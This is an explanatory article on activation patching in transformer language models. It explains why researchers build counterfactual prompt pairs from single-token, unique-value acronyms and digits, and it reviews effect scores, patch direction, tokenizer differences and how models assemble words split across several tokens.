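# Single-Token, Unique-Value Prompts for Causal Experiments on Transformers

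## Tokens, activation patching and what makes a comparison well defined

Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A researcher runs a language model on two similar prompts, copies some of the model's internal numbers (its activations) from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something in the copied activations. Patching is therefore a form of causal probing. Another approach trains a separate classifier to read information from the activations, but the classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

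What activation patching can show depends on the two prompts it compares. Researchers therefore often write artificial prompts, such as a small table of acronyms and digits in which every entry is a single token, no value occurs twice, and the two versions differ in one word. They do this because of how a language model splits text into tokens and what a patch copies.

### Tokens, and a table to work with

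Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word (a subword), a digit or a symbol. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's documentation lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 128,000 for Llama 3. Developers build these vocabularies to compress text. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that this suits numbers badly, because a numeral's meaning depends on its digits and their places, and the tokenizer may split it without regard to either.

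The running example is a table with three rows and three columns.

| | NBA | FBI | CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| DNA | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| GPS | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The model receives the table as plain text, row after row with vertical bars between the cells, followed by an unfinished line such as "Row DNA, column FBI:". The correct answer is 1. We write this question as (DNA, FBI) and call the whole text the clean prompt. A counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, is a version altered so that a different answer is correct. The column counterfactual changes the question to (DNA, CEO), whose answer is 6, and the row counterfactual changes it to (GPS, FBI), whose answer is 8. The table is the same in all three prompts.

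Each acronym and digit in the table is assumed to be one token. For digits, this depends on the tokenizer. Qwen models and the early Llama models have one token per digit, and newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. But *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts the number 9 as one token in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen and as two in Mistral and Phi, whose tokenizers put a separate space token in front. Acronyms are even less likely to be single tokens. They often have several valid splits, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives HIV as H plus IV. Anyone who uses the table has to check its entries with their model's tokenizer, in the full prompt, because most tokenizers attach a preceding space to a word, so DNA after a space and DNA at the start of a line can be different tokens.

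### From tokens to an answer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

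Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The word FBI in the question can therefore affect the answer at the end of the prompt only through attention heads. For a position i, a head computes a weight for every position j that it may draw on, forms the weighted sum of the (linearly transformed) vectors there, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at i. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token.

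The causal mask sets a head's attention weights on later positions to zero, so the computation at a position can use only that position and earlier ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes this as an order of computation, in which the model can compute the activation at a given position and layer once it has the activations at the same and earlier positions in the layers below.

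If two prompts are identical up to some token, their activations are therefore identical at every position before it, in every layer. When the table comes before the question, (DNA, FBI) and (DNA, CEO) produce the same activations at all table positions, so copying any of them from one run to the other has no effect. This null result follows from the order of the text and is not evidence that the model ignores the table. If the question comes before the table, the activations also differ at table positions, and an experimenter can test what those differences do.

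### Copying one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote the standard practical guide to the technique. Their procedure, applied to the column counterfactual, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, (DNA, FBI), and store its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, (DNA, CEO), and note the logits of 1 and 6 at the last position.
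3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the residual vector at the last position after layer 20, with the stored one from the same place.
4. Read the logits of 1 and 6 again.

The donor run supplies the activation, and the recipient run receives it. The patch overwrites only that activation in the recipient run, but the model computes every later step from the new value, so a single patch can have wide effects. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for each layer and position gives a grid of effects, known as a token-level attribution.

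Researchers also choose how much to copy. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that takes images as well as text, patches whole residual vectors, MLP layer outputs and the outputs of single attention heads. A residual patch replaces everything the model has computed at a position so far, whereas a head patch replaces only one head's contribution to the residual vector. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and then narrowing down. Testing heads one at a time takes many patches, since that model has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32). The study ranked the heads on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together, and reported its results on 500 pairs not used in either step. For comparison, it also patched random heads from the same layers.

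Patching the residual stream at the last position after the last layer always makes the counterfactual run produce the clean run's answer, so this success doesn't show where the model computed that answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches activations to find where added prefix vectors change a model's verdict on syllogisms, leaves out the final block for this reason.

### The logit difference and the effect score

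The usual measure of the output is the logit difference (LD): the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, here logit(1) − logit(6). To compare patches across prompts, researchers rescale it:

effect score = (LD_patch − LD_counterfactual) / (LD_clean − LD_counterfactual)

Suppose the clean run gives the token 1 a logit of 15 and the token 6 a logit of 11, so LD_clean is 4. The counterfactual run gives them logits of 10 and 16, so LD_counterfactual is −6. After the patch, the logits are 13 and 12, so LD_patch is 1. The effect score is (1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.7. A patch that has no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, for instance when a component works against the clean answer.

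Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because it cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally. In the table task, a head that favours digits over words would add the same amount to the logits of 1 and 6, so the subtraction would remove its effect. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead can miss heads that lower it. Zhang and Nanda saw this in indirect object identification, a task in which the model continues "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that lower the score of the right name. They detected both using the logit difference but missed one using probability, because the corrupted run gave the original name a probability of only 0.03 and a patch could barely lower it further.

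However, logit difference has its own weakness, because a patch can score well just by breaking the computation. If such a patch leaves 1 and 6 with equal logits, LD_patch is 0 and the effect score is (0 + 6) / 10 = 0.6, close to the 0.7 in the worked example. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise looking at the two logits separately. In the worked example, the logit of 1 rose from 10 to 13 while that of 6 fell from 16 to 12, so the patch did more than damage the wrong answer.

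### Which run receives the patch

The patches so far have copied activations from the clean run into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. It tests whether the copied activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising copies a counterfactual activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the answer. The two tests are not symmetric, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates.

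Denoising can miss the parts of an AND, where the answer depends on two pieces of information together. Suppose the clean prompt asks for row DNA and column FBI, with the answer 1, and the counterfactual prompt asks for (GPS, CEO), with the answer 5. If a researcher restores only the column information in the counterfactual run, the model should look up (GPS, FBI) and answer 8. The patch has worked as intended, but it has not raised the logit of 1. The logit difference between 1 and 5 may still change, because the logit of 5 has fallen. Noising detects each part separately. For example, copying only the column information from the counterfactual run into the clean run makes the model look up (DNA, CEO), so it no longer answers 1.

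With an OR, by contrast, restoring a component is more informative than corrupting it. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, while corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. In real models, such backup tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so corrupting the original component still had a smaller but detectable effect.

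In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this and add a third case, the ADDER, where contributions sum. Both directions find these contributions. They note that most methods for finding circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task) rely on noising, which leaves OR structures incomplete, so they propose running both directions and comparing the two lists of components. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also combines both directions.

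Sufficiency also doesn't establish where the decisive step happened. A clean activation copied from layer 20 already reflects the computation in all the clean layers below it, so it can restore the answer even if the decisive step happened at layer 12. The patched location then marks a point that the information passes through.

A score has to be reported with the direction of the patch, because the same value means different things in each direction. When clean activations are patched into the counterfactual run, 1 means full restoration. When counterfactual activations are patched into the clean run, a patch that has no effect leaves LD_patch equal to LD_clean and scores 1, while a patch that breaks the answer completely scores 0. *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above for a table lookup task much like the running example. Its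 method section describes copying corrupted activations into the clean run, but its appendix treats a score near 1 as full recovery of the correct logit difference, which fits only the opposite direction. The software library behind *reward-lens* (2026) uses another scale, on which 1 means that the patch has destroyed the model's preference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) avoids the problem by stating that every patch goes from the original run into the counterfactual one, with 0 for no change and 1 for a fully restored gap.

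### Three conditions on a pair of prompts

An effect score such as 0.7 has a definite meaning only if the two prompts have corresponding positions, differ in exactly one variable, and have distinct, readable answers.

**Positions correspond.** A patch copies a vector from a numbered position in one run to a numbered position in the other. If the tokenizer keeps FBI whole but splits CEO in two, the counterfactual prompt is one token longer, and everything after the column name shifts by one position. The vector from the end of the clean prompt would then land one token before the end of the counterfactual prompt. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by replacing key tokens with similar ones of equal length. Software may not catch a mismatch. The patching code in *reward-lens* cuts the donor's activations to the recipient's length and copies them by position number, which is correct for the pairs it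 was designed for, which share a prompt and differ only in the completion, but wrong for pairs whose question tokens have shifted. For prompts of unequal length, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* matches tokens by content and never patches the extra positions. Prompts of equal length can also be misaligned, because if one word is a token longer and a later word is a token shorter, everything between them is shifted by one position.

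**The answers are distinct and readable.** If the cells (DNA, FBI) and (DNA, CEO) both held 1, the logit difference would subtract a logit from itself, and the effect score would be zero divided by zero. The model must also answer both questions correctly, or at least prefer the correct answer of the two in each run. If changing the column barely affects the model's output, the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.2, a chance change of 0.3 in the numerator gives a score of 1.5. Qwen3-4B, the main model in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study, answered 90% of the lookup questions correctly, so even with a capable model there can be pairs that an experimenter should drop.

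The answers are readable if a single token at a known position separates them. The space before a digit can prevent this. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 treats this space as a separate token, so after "column FBI:" the model may well produce a space first and then the digit. The logits of 1 and 6 immediately after the colon would then compare two unlikely continuations. Ending the prompt with the space allows the logits to be read at the position where the digit should come next.

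**One variable differs.** Patching traces the difference between two prompts, not what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, translating the sentence into Italian locates where it handles the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" locates where it chooses the attribute. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, remark that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task.

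The choice of counterfactual affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject in the sentence about John and Mary, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead changed the first mention of the subject and the indirect object, almost every variant of patching found all three. In the table example, the column counterfactual can detect components that distinguish FBI from CEO, but it misses components that find the row DNA, because they do the same thing in both runs. The row counterfactual can detect those. A prompt that changes both row and column doesn't separate the two kinds of component, and it brings back the problem with the AND.

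A patching result can be ambiguous even when the two prompts differ by only one word. Asking for CEO instead of FBI changes both the cell the model must find and the digit it must produce, which goes from 1 to 6. A patch that restores the 1 may have copied either the cell's address or its content, and the score is the same in both cases.

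## Why digits and acronyms that are single tokens are used

Researchers prefer digits and acronyms that are single tokens for the table experiment, though they could use any numbers and column names. They can score a one-token answer with a single logit. One-token names also keep the two prompts the same length, so researchers can patch the position they intend.

### One logit for the whole answer

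A language model produces one token per forward pass (one run through all its layers), so when an answer takes three tokens, the logits at the end of the prompt score only the first.

Suppose the cell (DNA, FBI) holds 512, the cell (DNA, CEO) holds 517, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. The clean answer (5, 1, 2) and the counterfactual answer (5, 1, 7) both begin with the token 5. Because of this first-token collision, the logit difference at the end of the prompt is always 0 and the effect score is undefined, even if the model found the right cell both times. The score is also undefined when the two cells hold the same digit.

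Two different numbers drawn at random from 100 to 999 share their first digit 11% of the time, and a table of nine such numbers has at least one pair with the same first digit about 99.9% of the time.

A pair like 512 and 817 doesn't collide, but its logit difference compares only 5 with 8. A high effect score would show that the patch restored the first digit, but not whether it restored the other two. The model may not have computed them yet. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Some models wrote the sum as one token and others wrote one digit at a time. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the residual stream at the equals sign. By the last layer, the probes could read all three digits in the models that wrote the sum as one token, but only the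 first digit in the digit-by-digit models, where accuracy on the other two stayed near chance.

These models wrote the units digit first, so no digit depended on a later one. Baeumel and colleagues also tried the usual order, in which a carry from a later digit can change the first. With that order, the models that wrote one digit at a time held more information about later digits. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in those that also read their inputs digit by digit, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in those that read whole numbers.

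Table lookup involves no carrying, so a model that writes 51 digit by digit could copy the 5 first and fetch the 1 on the next pass. The end of the prompt may then hold only part of the answer. This is an extrapolation from small models doing addition, and a probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that it is absent. A one-token answer avoids this uncertainty and the extra methods needed to score several tokens.

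### Equal lengths inside the prompt

Now suppose the third column has the name HIV instead of CEO, and the tokenizer splits it into H and IV. Counted from the start of the question, the two prompts line up like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Row | DNA | , | column | FBI | : | |
| Counterfactual | Row | DNA | , | column | H | IV | : |

A patch at position 5 copies the vector for FBI onto H, and a patch at position 6 copies the vector for the colon onto IV, but the counterfactual run gives its answer at position 7. The effect score may therefore be low even at layers where the last position holds the answer. It may also be high for the wrong reason, because heads at position 7 can attend to position 6 and copy the finished answer from there.

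If the researcher renames a column in the table and the new name is one token longer, all the cells below it and the question shift by one position. A patch aimed at the digit 7 then overwrites the token just before the 7, such as a space or a vertical bar.

The shift doesn't have to disturb the model's own computation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, checked this for one group of heads in GPT-2 small, using the task about John and Mary. They patched these heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening into the original sentences, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. In the table example, the harm comes from copying between positions with different roles.

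Researchers who can't avoid names of more than one token have to match positions some other way or discard prompts. *Context Is King* (2026) lines up names at their last subwords, so if one name has two tokens and the other three, the patch overwrites only the last two. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of drug names, keeps a set of four matched prompts only if all four prompts have the same token count and so do their drug names. 168 sets passed this filter and another that required a measurable difference in the model's output.

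Two-token names would also keep the lengths equal, but each name would occupy two positions, and the researcher would have to find out which of them carries the information.

### How Qwen and Llama models split numbers

Whether 512 is one token or three depends on the model family. Most tokenizers cut text into pieces by a fixed rule, then form tokens within each piece. As Zai and Klampanos (2026) describe in *Peek2*, Llama 3 and OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer share a rule that cuts a run of digits into groups of up to three, from left to right. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, OpenAI's recent open-weight models also have a token for every number of up to three digits.

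Qwen's developers also started from the cl100k vocabulary, but according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) they split numbers into single digits. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.8 still does this. Zai and Klampanos list Qwen2.5 among the models with the cl100k rule, which is misleading for digits. According to the llama.cpp code-change note *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input*, the Qwen2 rule differs from Llama 3's only in how it treats digits.

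| | 7 | 512 | 1234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | 5, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Llama 3 | 7 | 512 | 123, 4 |

The numbers 512 and 517 therefore share a first token in Qwen but not in Llama 3. Llama 3 has the same problem with four-digit numbers, since 1234 and 1239 both begin with the token 123. The digits 0 to 9 are the safest choice for an experiment that compares the two families, because they are single tokens in both.

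Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned how their models tokenize numbers. 83 of the papers compared models that use two different kinds of number tokenization without commenting on the difference.

The cl100k rule also groups a word with one preceding space or symbol, but it doesn't do this for numbers. DNA can therefore be a different token at the start of a line than after a space, whereas the digit 7 is the same token after a space, a bar or a colon. In a table without spaces, the rule groups the bar with the letters that follow, as in "|FBI", and the tokenizer may then split the acronym in an unexpected place. Putting a bar and a space before every name, including the first one in each row, removes most of this variation.

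### Building a token pool

A pool is the set of digits and acronyms from which the researcher fills the tables. One way to build it is as follows.

1. List the candidates. For the cells these are the digits 0 to 9. For the row and column names they can be common acronyms, or all 17,576 combinations of three capital letters.
2. Encode each candidate in its exact context. Place it in a full prompt everywhere it may occur: after a bar and a space in the header row, at the start of a table row, and after "Row" or "column" in the question.
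3. Keep the candidates that are one token in all these places. For names, check also that the token in the table and the token in the question have the same number in the vocabulary. Otherwise the model has to match two different tokens, which is a slightly different task.
4. Repeat this with the tokenizer of every model in the comparison, and keep only the candidates that pass for all of them.
5. Match the names by frequency. Count how often each token occurs in a large sample of ordinary text, and take the clean and the counterfactual name from the same frequency band. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* makes such counts for whole vocabularies from public corpora, with 30 MB of text for each of its eight main domains.
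6. Encode the finished pair of prompts and compare the two lists of tokens. For a row or column counterfactual, they should have equal length and differ at exactly one position.

Step 6 also catches mistakes in the template, such as a space missing from only one of the prompts. Frequency matching makes the names in a pair comparable, but it can't make the pool representative of ordinary words, because strings that are single tokens are mostly common ones. Digits impose a tighter limit, since they can fill at most ten cells without repetition.

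### What digits and acronyms mean to the model

Digits and acronyms are convenient labels for the researcher, but the model has already learned about both in training. Digits have an order and a size, so if a row reads 1, 2, 3, the model could produce the 3 by counting instead of looking it up.

Multi-digit numbers have internal structure even when they are single tokens. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. This suggested that the model represents numbers digit by digit, even though its tokenizer has one token for each number from 0 to 999.

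To test this, they trained probes on the model's activations for numbers up to 2,000. Each probe predicts one digit as a point on a circle, and in base b the digit t has the coordinates

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number from a circle. In base 10, the digits are evenly spaced around the circle, with 9 next to 0. The probes recovered all the digits of a number with an accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. Accuracy was 0.67 and 0.72 in base 5, and below 0.2 in the other small bases. Reading the whole value from a single circle worked less than 1% of the time.

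Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these representations. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit's representation to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should change the digit by 5. If they changed the tens digit, for example, the model should answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change to a linear representation of the value worked less than 1% of the time. The digit representations therefore affect the output, but the success rate is modest, so the model may also use other representations. Levy and Geva also suggest that some information may have been passed on before layer 3.

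*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds related structure in the input embeddings of number tokens. In Llama 3 models, a linear probe on these embeddings can recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

In patching experiments, 512 and 517 are therefore probably not independent labels, even in Llama 3, because they share two of their three digits. A patch could restore just the digit that differs while the other two were already in place. Values that differ in every digit reduce this overlap, and single digits avoid it. Single digits still have neighbours on the circle, so researchers should assign them to cells at random and average over many tables.

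There are far more acronyms than digits, so the row and column names are easy to vary. But acronyms have meanings, and a model may associate NBA and FBI with different numbers. An obscure acronym would have fewer associations but is less likely to be a single token, because a tokenizer has a token for an acronym only if the string was common in the text used to build its vocabulary. The associations do limited harm in the lookup task, since nothing about the FBI implies that its column contains a 7. Zhang and colleagues similarly fill their tables with random values so that the model can't answer from memory.

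Acronyms of the same length can also differ in their number of tokens. GPT-2 has a single token for ABC but splits CKL into C, K and L. The model starts with one vector at one position for ABC, but with a separate vector for each letter of CKL, which it has to combine before it can treat CKL as one name. If the acronym is the answer, the model needs one prediction for ABC and three for CKL, each of which can depend on the letters before it.

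### Three earlier studies

Constraints like these go back to studies of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues built sentences about two people from 15 templates, 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, with every name and word one token long. Besides making two prompts comparable, this let them switch off a head by replacing its output at a position with the average over many sentences from the same template. Such an average makes sense only if the position has the same role in every sentence. One-token names also let them use the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

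*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses years, most of which GPT-2 splits into two tokens. Its prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The prompt already contains the first token of the end year, so the answer is still a single token.

Tokenization still limited which years Hanna and colleagues could use. GPT-2 encodes 1700 as a single token, so the token 17 followed by the token 00 never occurs in its ordinary input. They therefore excluded all single-token years. They used centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98, and dropped the highest and lowest correctly tokenized year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. For the counterfactual, they replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, which makes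 almost any end year valid.

The task has many correct answers, so a logit difference between two tokens would not have covered them all. The score was instead the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total probability of the rest. The full model scored 81.7%. A circuit within the model still scored 72.7% when the rest of the model received the counterfactual prompts. In this circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last few MLPs raise the probability of later years.

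In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied a task whose answers have several tokens. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model should write CKL. They required each noun to have exactly two tokens, with the space and capital letter in the first, as in " C" and "ane". Of 6,775 common nouns, 381 qualified. They also required each acronym to split into exactly three tokens, one per letter, which held for 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. They then dropped those containing X, Q or U, because few common nouns begin with those letters, which left 1,154. These acronyms are rare, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. All 800 prompts had the same token layout, although none of the nouns was a single token.

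They scored each letter separately, as its logit minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, and the average was 2.22. They also made three kinds of counterfactual for each letter. For the third letter, after "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", these were:

- **Current word:** Lender becomes Tandem, which changes the correct letter from L to T.
- **Previous words:** Cane and Knee become Ego and Icy.
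- **Previous letters:** the letters CK, which the prompt already contains, become BJ.

Patching with the current word changed showed that the word's capital letter reaches the end of the prompt from layer 8 onwards, mainly through four heads. These heads, which García-Carrasco and colleagues call letter mover heads, attend to the capital letter with its preceding space and raise the logit of the same letter without the space, which is a different token. Patching the MLPs made little difference.

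Changing the previous letters had a larger effect than changing the previous words, whose effect was spread over many heads. The model therefore seems to determine its position in the phrase mainly from the letter before, though it can also get this information, more weakly, from the earlier words. A counterfactual that changed everything at once could not have separated these two sources. The full circuit has eight heads, and when García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the model predicted the acronyms as well as before, or slightly better.

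## What a model does with a word split into several tokens

A model that receives CKL as C, K and L has to combine the three tokens into one name, which it usually does in its early layers at the position of L. Researchers call this detokenization, and it complicates activation patching because information about the word moves between positions. A patch at the position of C can change the model's answer when applied at one layer but have almost no effect a few layers later.

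### How a word comes together

Suppose a question names the column HIV, which the tokenizer splits into H and IV. Because of the causal mask, the computation at H can't use the token IV. The position of IV is the first that can use both, and the model assembles the word there:

1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position represents only its own token.
2. In an early layer, attention heads at the IV position read the vector at the H position and add a transformed version of it to the residual stream.
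3. MLPs at the IV position turn this mixture into a representation of HIV.
4. In later layers, heads at later positions can read this representation from the IV position.

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 support these steps. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to "social security" but hardly at all when only one of the words is present. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, so reliably identifying the compound takes several neurons.

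In the *Fact Finding* series, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn them into a representation that includes the sport. In the second post, the researchers replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages. Accuracy fell only slightly, so attention had mostly gathered the parts of the name before layer 2.

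The last position also loses information about the separate tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the current and preceding tokens from a vector. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) copied the last subword's vector into a new prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the multi-token words, no layer's vector worked. The model may still represent some of those words in a form that the test can't detect, but a researcher can't assume that every split word is represented as a complete unit at its last subword.

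Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the assembled word affects the model's answer. They split country names that are normally single tokens and asked the model for each country's capital. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, accuracy fell from 88% to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs reduced it only to 74%.

### Pairs of words that share a subword

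Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLPs. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and ran each one both whole and split into two subwords. They could then compare the model's representation of the split word with its representation of the whole word.

Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two residual vectors:

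canonicity = cos(vector at the last subword, vector at the single token)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Both come from layer 30, which is the second-to-last of the 32 layers because the numbering starts at 0. "Layer 1" in the results is therefore the second layer.

Canonicity also predicts whether the model continues a split word as it would the single token. The most likely next token was the same in both cases for 78% of the splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, but only 24% of those in the lowest fifth. For example, the model continues "ad" plus "vanced" much as it continues the single token "advanced". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

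Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that share one subword, where the model assembles one word well and the other badly. The two splits differ in canonicity by at least 0.30.

| Shared subword | Assembled well | Assembled badly | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

They copied activations at the second subword from the run on the well-assembled word into the run on the badly assembled one. For the first pair in the table, they checked whether the run on "err" plus "or" now produced the representation of "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes, so it works like the effect score. A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patched run matches the donor word's representation as closely as the donor run does.

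When the pairs shared the last subword, patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity to the donor word from 0.44 to 0.69. The donor runs averaged 0.91, so the patch closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect. This is expected because both runs have the same token at the patched position, and only attention can bring the difference between "po" and "err" to that position.

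When the pairs shared the first subword, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap. The heads read the same first token in both runs and write almost the same vector, so the patch transfers almost nothing. Patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. That output already reflects the donor's second token, so this result alone doesn't show that the MLP assembles the word by itself. When Busigin and Pinter set the output to zero in runs that normally succeed, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The layer 1 MLP therefore helps assemble the word, but it isn't the only component that does.

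Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, so the 53% might have had nothing to do with assembling words. To check this, Busigin and Pinter patched the same attention output between 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The two-word sequences have no single-token version, so Busigin and Pinter scored both these and the split words by similarity to the donor run's vector. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for the two-word sequences and 50.8% for the split words.

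The study's main limitation is that it covers only words that also exist as single tokens. Rare terms and names that the tokenizer always splits have no single-token version to compare with, but researchers are most likely to have trouble with these words. Low canonicity also doesn't prove that assembly has failed, since the model could represent the same word in a different direction. Because the pairs combine a clear success with a clear failure, the percentages may not hold for a typical word.

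### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter measured how many layers the process takes by patching the whole residual vector at the last subword, one layer at a time, for words that differ only in their first subword. The table covers six of their twelve models and gives the first layer at which the patch closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 subwords | 3 subwords | 4 subwords |
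|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

A model's position encoding represents the order of its tokens. A learned encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the token's vector. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi reduces attention as that distance grows. All twelve models assemble words through attention and then MLPs, but for words split into two tokens, the six models with rotary encoding reach the 80% mark by layer 3, while the five with learned encoding reach it between layers 5 and 10.

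Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head that can use distance directly finds the preceding subword in one step. The pattern doesn't seem to come from the tokenizer or the training text. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both, yet GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, reaches the mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which has learned encoding, reaches it at layer 5. The two also differ in size, but size doesn't separate the groups across the twelve models.

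In longer words, the middle subwords pass information along. In runs that assemble the word well, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from the paired runs that fail. Canonicity at the last subword fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words, even though the middle tokens were the same in both runs. A patch at a middle subword can therefore have an effect even if the two prompts don't differ there.

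### What happens to the heatmap

Researchers often draw a token-level attribution as a heatmap, with one column per position and one row per layer. For a split word whose first subword differs between the two prompts, the large effects start in the first subword's column, move to the last subword's column, and end in the column for the prompt's final position. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured the second move in a factual recall task. In early and middle layers, patching the token that names the entity transferred the entity's identity in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, the rate for the entity token fell to 2% to 4%, and the rate for the final token rose to 88% to 97%.

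A strong effect at one position is therefore specific to a particular layer, and it doesn't mean that the token at that position supplied the information. In the "po" plus "or" example, the decisive activation is soon found at "or", the token that both words share.

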